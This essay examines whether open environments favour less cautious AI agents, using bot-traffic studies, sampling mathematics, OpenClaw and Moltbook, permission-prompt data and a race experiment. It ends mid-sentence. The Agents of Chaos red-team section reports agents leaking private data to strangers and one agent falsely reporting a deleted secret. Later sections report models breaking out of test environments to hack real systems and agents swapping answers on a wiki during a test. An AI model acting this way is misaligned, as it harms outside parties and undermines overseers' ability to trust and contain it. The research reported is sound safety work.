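# Which AI agents others meet first, and whether that selects against caution

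## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as browsing, messaging, buying or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Some agents ask before they spend money, follow the rules websites set for automated visitors and limit how often they send requests, while others do none of this. Agents that start earlier or contact more parties turn up in more places, so the agents that people and other agents meet are not a representative sample of those that exist. If careless agents also start earlier and contact more parties, most first encounters will be with them, and they might gain a lasting advantage.

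The first visitor to a small new online shop is almost certainly a bot (an automated program). To let browsers connect securely, the shop needs a certificate, and nearly all the authorities that issue certificates enter each new one in a public log, which many bots read. In *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis measured how fast those bots act. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they obtained 4,657 certificates for web addresses that contained random characters and that they advertised nowhere else. The first request came 5.9 minutes after the certificate on average, and after 12 seconds in the quickest case. Over ten weeks, the sites received 1.5 million requests from 31,898 IP addresses, all of them from bots, since no person had any way to find the sites.

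Few of these visitors followed the conventions for bots. Only 2 to 5% requested robots.txt, a text file that states what automated visitors may fetch but doesn't itself block anything. Between 76 and 85% identified themselves as ordinary web browsers, but the technical fingerprints of their connections suggested that only 2 to 12% were. Some of this disguise has a legitimate purpose. It was most common at addresses that imitated well-known brands, and Kondracki and colleagues think this is because anti-phishing firms patrol such addresses and hide their identity so that scammers cannot show them a harmless page.

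Newer measurements are similar. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, put 20 websites on newly bought .com domains and counted between 313 and 674 distinct visitors at each, mostly scrapers (programs that copy pages) and other bots. They had submitted the sites to search engines, which made them easier to find. Several AI chatbots identified themselves as generic browsers when they fetched the pages. On a trap site described in HUMAN Security's *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (2025), 69.5% of bot traffic came from scanners looking for security holes, far more than from scrapers or search crawlers. HUMAN sells protection against bots, and this was one site, but the result suggests that not every early visitor is there to collect text.

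Most of these bots are not AI agents, but they are evidence of who reaches unguarded systems first, and AI agents now reach the same systems. *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking* (Zorz, 2026) reports a 30-day analysis by Akamai, which carries and protects web traffic. Online shops received 44.8% of the POST requests that verified AI bots sent. A POST request submits something to a site, such as a login, a full cart or a checkout, while a GET request only asks for a page. Akamai did not disclose which of these actions the bots were performing, so the figure does not show that AI agents are buying things at scale.

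### Agents, open environments and caution

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from simpler uses of a language model by the loop they run. An agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. They also sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may run every agent, several organisations may send agents into a common space under agreed rules, or agents may meet with no shared framework. In the last case, no central party vouches for an unfamiliar participant, and a deployer cannot assume that the participant is an AI.

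An open environment is a place where an agent can contact others without anyone approving it first, such as the public web or email. In a gated environment, an agent must identify itself or pass a review before it can act. An online shop can contain both. Its product pages are open to any visitor, while its checkout may accept agents through a scheme such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, in which the cardholder authorises the agent and the merchant can recognise that an agent is paying.

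A growing share of what agents do seems to happen in open environments. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of tools that connect AI models to outside software. General-purpose tools, which work in unconstrained settings like the open web, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Tools for acting, such as controlling a browser or running arbitrary code, made up 94% of general-purpose downloads. Downloads are only a loose proxy for use, but the trend is clear.

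Caution means behaviour or design that accepts delay or lost opportunities in order to avoid harm. Examples are testing before release, asking for confirmation, refusing, limiting request rates, identifying oneself, and obeying access rules. A less constrained agent takes fewer of these precautions. "Less constrained" does not describe the agent's ability or its owner's intentions.

An agent's speed doesn't show how careful it is. A shopping agent could compare a thousand prices in a second and still be careful, if it used its own name and an interface that the shops provide for the purpose, then waited for its owner to approve the purchase. HUMAN's researchers followed a scanner, nicknamed the "Romanian Distillery" after the registered owner of its IP addresses, that came back to their trap site after 2 days, then 4, then 8, then 16. Despite these long pauses, it was not careful, because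 it gave no name and was looking for files that hold passwords and keys.

Different forms of caution can hold an agent back in different ways. Testing before release delays its arrival. Rate limits, refusals and pauses for confirmation lower its contact rate, the number of parties it approaches (or requests it sends) per unit of time. An agent that gives its name loses no time but is easier to block, which lowers its acceptance rate, the fraction of its contacts that get past filters and that recipients act on. Caution can put an agent at a disadvantage in encounters only if it delays the agent's arrival or lowers one of these two rates.

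### Three statements in one

The claim that open environments select against caution bundles together three statements:

1. Sampling: encounters over-represent less constrained agents, compared with their share of all agents.
2. Selection: that over-representation makes less constrained agents more common, because people copy, adopt or keep them more than others.
3. Belief: people and agents judge all agents by the ones they met first.

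Any of these can be true when the others are false. A scraper may visit every new shop in the country without any owner installing a copy of it, which is sampling without selection. A firm may replace a careful coding agent with a less constrained one because the new one finishes more work. This is selection even if no outsider ever meets either agent. A shop owner who meets a representative mix of agents can still form a fixed opinion from the first one.

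The claim does not come from a single paper. The sampling part is ordinary statistics, and most of the numbers on contact come from measurements of the web. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives a broad evolutionary version of the selection part, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists selection pressures among seven risk factors for multi-agent systems. Economists have hardly begun to study the selection part. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) presents how competition shapes which agents firms train and deploy as an important question that economists have the tools to answer.

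### Who makes first contact

The sampling statement can be made exact under simple assumptions. Suppose there are N agents and M recipients. A fraction $p_i$ of the agents is of type i (its population share), and each agent of that type makes $r_i$ contacts a day, choosing recipients at random. Contacts arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Each recipient then receives contacts from type i at the rate $\lambda_i = N p_i r_i / M$ per day, and the chance of having received none by time t is $e^{-\lambda_i t}$.

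Type i is first if one of its contacts arrives at some moment t and no other type has arrived by then. Adding up over all moments gives

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\, e^{-\sum_{j \neq i} \lambda_j t}\, dt = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j} = \frac{p_i r_i}{\sum_j p_j r_j}$$

N and M cancel, so the chance that a recipient meets type i first depends only on population shares and contact rates. It equals type i's share of all contacts.

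Suppose ninety cautious agents each make 1 contact a day and ten less constrained agents each make 20. The ten make 200 of the 290 daily contacts, so they account for 69% of first encounters although they are 10% of the agents. They reach that share just by making more contacts, without having to be better at anything or more attractive to anyone.

Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. Arratia and Goldstein (2010), in *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility*, explain it with a school cafeteria. An interviewer asks students how many people sat at their lunch table. Twenty percent say they ate alone, 30% sat in a pair, 30% in a group of three and 20% in a group of four. It is tempting to conclude that 20% of the tables had one person. But 100 such students fill 20 single tables, 15 tables of two, 10 of three and 5 of four, which makes 50 tables, and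 40% of them had one person. A table of four has four chances to be in the survey. In symbols, if X is the size of a randomly chosen table and X\* the size of the table where a randomly chosen student sat,

$$P(X^* = k) = \frac{k\,P(X = k)}{E[X]}$$

Put contact rate in place of table size and this is the first-contact formula again.

A better-known version is the inspection paradox. If buses come at random moments, one an hour on average, a passenger who turns up at an arbitrary time waits an average of one hour, not half an hour. Long gaps take up more time, so the passenger is more likely to arrive during one, and the gap they arrive in lasts two hours on average. Similarly, a contact is more likely to come from an agent that makes many. In the example, the average agent makes 2.9 contacts a day, but the average contact comes from an agent that makes 14.1.

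A size-biased sample never contains anything of size zero, just as a telephone survey never reaches a household without a telephone. An agent that waits for others to approach it initiates no contact, so it never appears in anyone's log of incoming visitors, however many such agents exist.

Real contacts are not random, which limits how literally anyone should take the 69%. Most of the IP addresses that Kondracki and colleagues recorded visited only the addresses that imitated brands, so two shops that open on the same day can meet quite different visitors. The result also depends on whether the observer counts requests or first encounters. In early November 2021, a single bot pushed the daily total in the same experiment above 100,000 requests, several times the usual level. That bot accounted for most of the requests, but it could count as a first encounter at most once for each site.

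### A head start

The formula assumes that everyone starts at the same moment. Now let the less constrained agents arrive T days before the cautious ones, perhaps because their developers skipped a round of testing. Write $\lambda_L$ for the rate at which less constrained agents reach a given recipient and $\lambda_C$ for the cautious agents' rate once they exist. During the head start a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda_L T}$ of recipients meet a less constrained agent. The rest meet one first with the usual probability. Together,

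$$P(\text{less constrained first}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda_L T}\,\frac{\lambda_C}{\lambda_L + \lambda_C}$$

With 1,000 recipients, the ten busy agents together reach each recipient an average of 0.2 times a day. After seven days, 75% of recipients have met a less constrained agent before any cautious one exists. Of the remaining 25%, 69% also meet a less constrained agent first, for a total of about 92%.

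| Head start | Recipients who meet a less constrained agent before any cautious one exists | Recipients who meet a less constrained agent first, overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 1 day | 18% | 75% |
| 7 days | 75% | 92% |
| 30 days | 99.8% | 99.9% |

These percentages depend on the number of recipients, which had cancelled out of the simpler formula. If the same 100 agents are spread over 100,000 recipients instead of 1,000, a week's head start hardly matters, because the early agents reach only 1.4% of the recipients in that time and the overall figure is still 69%. Being early helps when the early agents can reach a large share of the recipients before the others arrive.

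A head start can also last after new rules take effect. Halfway through their experiment, Seiden and colleagues took ten of their sites offline and used robots.txt files to ask all bots to stay away from the other ten. They questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later. Neither measure did much to stop a chatbot from repeating a site's content if a search engine or the chatbot's provider had already stored it.

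### Filters

So far every contact has counted. In practice recipients ignore, block or filter many of them, and the acceptance rate $a_i$ enters the formula as one more factor:

$$\text{encounter share of type } i = \frac{p_i r_i a_i}{\sum_j p_j r_j a_j}$$

Each less constrained agent makes 20 times as many contacts as a cautious one. A filter that passes 1 in 20 of the less constrained agents' contacts, and all of the cautious agents' contacts, therefore leaves 10 against 90. This returns the less constrained agents' share of encounters to 10%, equal to their share of the population. A stricter filter makes them rarer in encounters than in the population. A filter that passes half of their contacts leaves 100 against 90, or 53%, so recipients still meet them more often than they meet cautious agents.

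Some real filters let through fewer than 1 in 20 contacts, at least from particular targets. HUMAN reports that it blocked 98% of the Romanian Distillery's traffic. At that rate, the less constrained agents in the example would supply 4 of 94 accepted contacts, or about 4%. This is a vendor's account of its success against one operation, and such a figure cannot include scanners that the vendor never recognised.

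A filter changes the less constrained agents' share of contacts only through the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates, so it can block nearly all bots and leave that share unchanged. In PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), the owner of a database of charitable donors reports that visitors solve 0.24% of the puzzles that the site uses to tell people from machines. The puzzles work very well against bots in general, but they can't tell a cautious agent from a careless one. If they pass the same tiny fraction of both, the less constrained agents still make 69% of the contacts that get through. A filter that recognises only agents that give their names can select against caution. If it stops half of the cautious agents' contacts and none of the others', the less constrained share rises to 82%.

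Filters and head starts also interact. If the 1-in-20 filter stays in place and the less constrained agents again start seven days early, about 16% of recipients meet one of them first. That is far below 92% but still above the 10% who do so with the filter when everyone starts together, because no cautious agent competes during the first week with the few contacts that pass the filter.

### From encounters to population

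None of this makes careless agents more numerous. Passengers land in long gaps between buses, and the gaps do not get longer as a result. For selection, some agents must leave more copies than others, and the copies must resemble the originals. The Price equation, which George Price derived for evolutionary biology, keeps the account. Let z be a trait, w the number of copies that an agent leaves in the next round (counting the agent itself if it stays in use), and $\bar z$ and $\bar w$ their averages:

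$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

The first term is selection, which spreads the trait if agents that have it leave more copies. In the second term, $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies, so this term is zero if copying is faithful.

Let z = 1 for a cautious agent and z = 0 for a less constrained one, so that $\bar z$, the cautious share, is 0.9. Assume that copies are proportional to contacts, with w = 1 for cautious agents and w = 20 for the rest. The average w is 2.9. The covariance of w and z is 0.9 − 2.9 × 0.9 = −1.71, and dividing by 2.9 gives a change of −0.59. The cautious share falls from 90% to 31% in one round and to about 2% after a second.

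This result depends on the very strong assumption that every contact is equally likely to produce a copy, whether the recipient welcomed it, ignored it or reported it as abuse. It also requires the whole population to turn over in each round. Suppose instead that existing agents stay in use and that one contact in a hundred leads somebody to adopt another copy. Cautious agents then have w = 1.01, less constrained ones have w = 1.20, and the cautious share falls only from 90% to 88% in one round. After ten such rounds, it is 62%. A weak link between encounters and adoption would therefore slow the process but not stop it.

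If cautious agents' contacts lead to adoption 20 times as often, both types grow at the same rate and their shares don't change. If contacts never lead to adoption, the covariance is zero and so is the change, even if less constrained agents make up 69% of encounters. The second term can also favor caution. Suppose half of the people who copy a less constrained agent add the missing restraints to their copy. Under the extreme assumption that copies are made in proportion to contacts, the cautious share would then end the round at 66% rather than 31%.

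Treating w as constant is also a simplification, because an agent's success can depend on which other agents are around. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that one type of agent may work better with its own kind, while another may do well by exploiting the first. Less constrained agents might profit while most of their counterparties are trusting, then stop profiting once everyone has put up defences. Calculating a single round would not show this change.

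### Judging all agents by the first ones

The belief statement is about an error that the cafeteria interviewer could also make. A shop owner who keeps a careful tally finds that 69% of the agents who contact the shop are less constrained, and concludes that 69% of all agents are. The true figure is 10%, but less constrained agents make 20 contacts for every one the others make. Anyone who knows these rates can correct the bias by dividing each type's share of encounters by its contact rate. This gives 69/20 = 3.45 for less constrained agents and 31/1 = 31 for the others, or about 10% and 90% of the total.

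But the owner does not know how often each agent contacts others, and cannot learn this from one shop's log. Among 1,000 recipients, a given less constrained agent reaches a given shop about once every 50 days, and a given cautious agent about once every 1,000 days. For weeks, each looks to the owner like an unfamiliar agent that visited once. Only someone who sees traffic across many sites, such as a large network company, can tell that one of them has visited far more sites than the other.

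Whether the belief is an error depends on what the owner wants to know. For deciding how to guard the door, 69% is the right number, since the next visitor will come from the same skewed stream. The owner goes wrong by applying that number to agents in general, for instance when considering whether to use one. Reid and colleagues recommend something close to the harsh version as policy. They argue that a deployer in an open environment should assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first, because evidence of trustworthiness builds up only over repeated interactions and an adversary can fake it. This is sensible advice for each deployer, but it also means that a cautious agent is distrusted at first because of how other agents have behaved.

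### What a real test would have to measure

Applying this to an actual setting requires estimates of three quantities. Contact rates are the easiest to estimate because servers keep logs. The PatronView site recorded 214 page loads by bots for every one by a person, and its owner found that Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI crawlers and other bots produced 80 to 95% of the traffic to a New York water-quality charity over 20 days. The crawlers slowed the site for people even though the charity welcomes reuse of its data and offers tools for bulk download. These figures come from individual sites whose owners wrote about them because the problem was bad, and the charity's figure rests on the inference that readers around the world have little interest in the region's water. The figures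 also measure requests, while first encounters depend on how many parties an agent approaches.

Logs are much worse for identifying which type of agent a visitor is, since so many visitors give a false name. Seiden and colleagues partly solved this problem. Their server filled ten blanks on each page with invented facts, such as a home town or a favourite food, which differed for each combination of stated identity and network. Two months later they asked chatbots about the people and companies on the pages. When a chatbot repeated a home town that the server had shown to only one visitor, they knew which visitor had supplied it. The method connects disguised scrapers to the companies that use their material. It would not work for an agent that acts on a page and never reports what it read.

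Acceptance rates are harder to measure, because a recipient has to record what its filter blocked and what it let through, separately for cautious and less constrained agents. Vendors and site owners usually publish an overall blocking rate, which isn't enough to calculate the ratio between the two groups' acceptance rates.

Adoption is the hardest quantity to measure, and the selection statement depends on it. A web server log can record which agent came to a shop first, but not whether the owner later installed that agent, bought through it or told a friend about it. The link between first contact and adoption could be strong where buyers show first-proposal bias, a tendency to accept the first offer they receive without comparing later ones. It could be absent, or even negative, where the first contact was a scraper that slowed the site down.

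## How release decisions decide which agents arrive first

The calculation above took the length of a head start as given. In practice, developers determine that length when they decide how long to test an agent, who gets access first, and how much the agent may do without asking.

### How caution uses up time

Anthropic has documented one such release in enough detail to show what took the time. Claude Code, its programming agent, originally asked users to approve every file change and command. In "auto mode", an automated check reviews each action instead and blocks only the risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several months of testing, in which staff and outside firms attacked the system and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

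Staged access took even longer. Anthropic previewed auto mode for customers on one plan in March 2026 and made it the default for individuals and teams on August 14. Large corporate customers still had to switch it on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review it. In late October, seven months after the preview, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other apps.

A developer can also withhold a model, or give it only to selected customers. The delay lasts as long as the developer likes, although it stops mattering once a rival releases an equivalent model.

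Confirmation prompts slow an agent down after its release. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with prompts on, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Suppose each step takes an agent one minute and requires a prompt, which its owner takes four minutes on average to notice and answer. The agent then completes 12 steps an hour instead of 60, and none while the owner sleeps.

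Users who didn't want to wait for auto mode could use a Claude Code setting that turns off every permission prompt. Its name begins with "dangerously", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it unsafe in most situations. Users could therefore run Claude Code unchecked throughout the months Anthropic spent on auto mode, the checked version.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

In early 2026 the less constrained alternative came from outside the large companies. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's email, browser, files and messaging apps, and runs around the clock. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, had left his PDF software company in 2023. He said he built the first version because he "was annoyed that it didn't exist", and it took him one hour, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*.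 By early February it had more than 145,000 stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub and had drawn 2 million visitors in a week.

One person could move this fast because OpenClaw has no model of its own. The user picks one, such as Claude from Anthropic or Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their developers had already spent months training and testing these models, and a model trained to refuse certain requests would still tend to refuse them inside OpenClaw. But the restraints around the model, such as which accounts it can reach and whose messages it acts on, depend largely on how each user sets up OpenClaw.

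Nothing in this story shows that caution kept the large companies from offering the same thing. They may have had other priorities. But if a company had held back such an assistant for testing, other people could still have built one first from the models it already sold.

Moltbook followed on January 27, 2026. It is a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where AI agents write the posts, comment and vote. One of its founders said publicly that AI had written all of the site's code. The security company Wiz browsed the site as an ordinary visitor would and, within minutes, found that anyone could read and change its entire database, including the keys that controlled 1.5 million agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* also reports that the site had no limit on how many agents one person could register and no way to verify that an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as agents. Moltbook's team closed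 the holes in the database a little over three hours after Wiz's first message.

Because these checks are missing, Moltbook's registration totals are nearly meaningless as a count of agents. The site registered 2.6 million accounts within weeks, and a screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows the homepage counter above 2.8 million. When the counter stood at 1.5 million, Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in the database, an average of 88 agents each. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looked for batches of agents whose names differed only by a number or a common ending. Of 22,020 early agents, 31% belonged to batches of three or more, and the largest batch had 167.

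Far fewer agents ever posted or commented. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 that did so between the launch and October 6. It reported this as 12% of registered accounts, using the early count of 1.5 million. Against 2.8 million it is less than 7%, so the homepage overstated the number of agents a visitor could have met by a factor of about 15. Most of these agents arrived soon after the launch. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), using separately collected data, found 175,036 by March 29. Activity peaked near 124,000 agents a week during the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

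Even the active accounts are hard to classify. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the instructions that determine what a Moltbook agent talks about and how. Some people also got around the site's verification to run spam campaigns. A reckless post may therefore come from a reckless agent, a careful agent with a reckless owner, or a person.

The large developers responded to all this by hiring the people behind it. Anthropic quarreled with Steinberger over the project's original name, Clawdbot, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg contacted him personally, and on February 15 OpenAI announced that he would join the company. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. In March Meta bought Moltbook and hired both founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. The Next Web's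 *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* says that none of the site's troubles "was disqualifying". Two deals are not much evidence, but other developers could reasonably conclude that arriving early is rewarded even when the security is poor. Being first helped Moltbook's founders much more than it helped keep the site's agents active.

### What strangers could get an OpenClaw agent to do

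In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied what can go wrong when such agents meet people other than their owners. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account and access to a shared chat server. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them.

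The agents carried out most requests from strangers that didn't look harmful. One gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for it. In a third case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret. The agent eventually disabled its own email program and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the provider's mailbox.

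Two of the findings concern contact rates. When an owner told an agent to check its email and respond where appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly, because nobody had told it when a conversation was finished. An agent can thus contact people far too often without anyone wanting it to. But agents with few restraints don't always have a high contact rate. OpenClaw wakes its agents every 30 minutes by default so that they can act unprompted, and these agents hardly ever did. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently.

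The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and one example was enough. They also gave the agents unrestricted control of their machines, which is not OpenClaw's default, and let strangers write to them directly, which its security recommendations advise against. An owner who followed the recommendations would have exposed much less. How many owners follow them is a separate question, and it matters more for the agents that strangers actually meet.

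### What established developers disclose

OpenClaw appeared too late for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, in which Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. They found 95 candidates through AI-assisted searches. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle varied tasks. It also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and important by some measure, such as having 20,000 GitHub stars, 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

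The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety testing. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, and could document it only for Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Only four agents had safety documentation for the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The largest AI companies disclosed the most. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, while Moonshot's agent and Manus, another general-purpose agent, each had information in one.

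Developers may have run tests that the Index doesn't list, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence, and only four companies sent substantive comments. They also didn't record how long developers spent on testing, so the Index can't show whether agents with less testing came out sooner. The Index is still indirectly relevant to selection, because customers who can't find out whether an agent was tested can't prefer tested agents. A developer who spends three months on tests then releases later and gets no credit for the testing.

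The leading AI companies and the Chinese developers in the Index have their own models, but most of the other developers relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. If one developer holds back an agent, a competitor can therefore easily use the same models to release a similar one with fewer checks.

### When users switch the prompts off

An agent's owner may also remove its restraints after release. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts off by the summer of 2026. 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the agent's commands. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were so broad that they effectively let every command run.

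People also loosen control as they gain experience. In a February 2026 Anthropic study summarised by The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often. Some had presumably switched from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in, a different form of caution that doesn't make the agent wait.

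Where the prompts stayed on, users approved 97% of them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate is not alarming in itself. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual requests.

To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on programming tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Low stakes less easily explain the decline over the session, since the stakes were just as low at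 the start.

Other evidence supports the view that many approvals are poorly informed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. All the reports describe failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval ends well.

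Letting people write their own rules in advance may not help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when the agent asked. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who judged every action one by one.

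Programmers describe themselves as more discriminating than Anthropic's measurements suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 programmers and surveyed 115 others. The programmers said they draw firmer lines around sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task, and that trust and time pressure affect how closely they look. They may intend to draw these lines and still behave as Anthropic measured, especially late in a long session.

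A product's default settings are therefore a poor guide to the agents that others meet. With the four-minute delays assumed above, two copies of the same agent released on the same day would differ fivefold in contact rate if one owner answered approval prompts and the other had turned them off. Most of the data, though, come from programming, where an agent works mainly on its owner's files and seldom contacts strangers. Agents that browse the web differ more in their defaults. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before a checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent Comet proceeds on its own once given a task.

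Auto mode also shows that a restraint doesn't have to slow an agent down much. An automated check takes only moments and runs at any hour, so the agent in the earlier example would work at close to 60 steps an hour with most of its dangerous commands blocked. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although that may be because keener programmers adopted it first. To the extent that such checks work, they weaken the link between caution and a low contact rate.

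### Does falling behind make people careless?

If a rival's early release pushed other developers to skip their own tests, one careless agent could make the whole field less cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for this kind of reaction in a game with 338 participants recruited online.

Pairs of participants played two companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned them 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but risked losing everything. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which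 they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% behaved no more safely than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The result in the title comes from later exploratory analysis.

The clearest pattern there was imitation. When the race was level, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Race position had a weaker effect. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the model left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who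 had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimated effect of a lead was a slight increase in those odds.

We can't infer from this experiment how firms behave. The participants were individuals playing for small stakes over about nine rounds, with no customers, regulators or reputation to lose, and an accident harmed only the player who caused it. Every participant had a rival, so there was no group without competition to compare them with. The rules also made Unsafe development faster and better paid, so the experiment can't show whether that is true of real agents. It does make it plausible that people copy a competitor's shortcuts when they can see that the shortcuts are profitable.

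### Releases that ran the other way

Several cases from 2026 don't fit the idea that careless agents always arrive first. In the most important one, people who already use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can get an agent through a product update, without installing anything from GitHub. The developer's default restraints apply to everyone who doesn't change them. For many people, the first agent of their own therefore comes from a large developer with safeguards, even if the first agent to contact their website or inbox comes from somebody else. The sampling formula describes only the first agent to contact them, but adoption depends on their experience with the first agent of their own.

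A company that withholds a model doesn't necessarily leave the market to its competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, this was a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

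Whether a less constrained rival could have arrived in those two months depends on how far ahead Anthropic was. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. If competitors kept to that trend, the safeguarded version reached the public well before they could match the restricted one. A developer with a two-week lead would have risked being overtaken during the same delay. Holding back a model also differs from holding back a product like OpenClaw, because nobody else can build on an unreleased model.

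Moonshot took another route with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. Anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it without Moonshot's supervision, so safeguards on the company's own servers would not have been enough. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before it released the weights in November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This was a real precaution that users can't turn off with a setting, but the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. A year earlier, Staufer and colleagues had found almost no safety information about Moonshot's agent, so missing documents don't necessarily mean that a developer takes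 no precautions.

### Encounters nobody chose

Testing delays an agent's arrival only if the agent stays inside the test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).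 The owners of these systems met an agent because a precaution had failed, without any decision to release it.

In September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents, which researchers believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to exchange answers during a timed test. Volunteers then searched the web for similar names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how they traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and much of the evidence was not independently confirmed. By then OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, and the volunteers could not tell who was running the agents on most of the other sites.

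## Spam and social bots: when contacting everyone costs almost nothing

The number of strangers a running agent reaches depends largely on what each contact costs its owner. Email has long been the clearest example, because sending one more message costs almost nothing. Spammers automated first contact well before AI agents existed, and researchers have measured how many messages they sent, how many were delivered and how few got the response the spammers wanted.

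### The sender's rule

Let c be the cost of sending one message, q the chance that it leads to a sale, and m the profit on a sale. One more message brings in qm on average, so it pays to send it whenever

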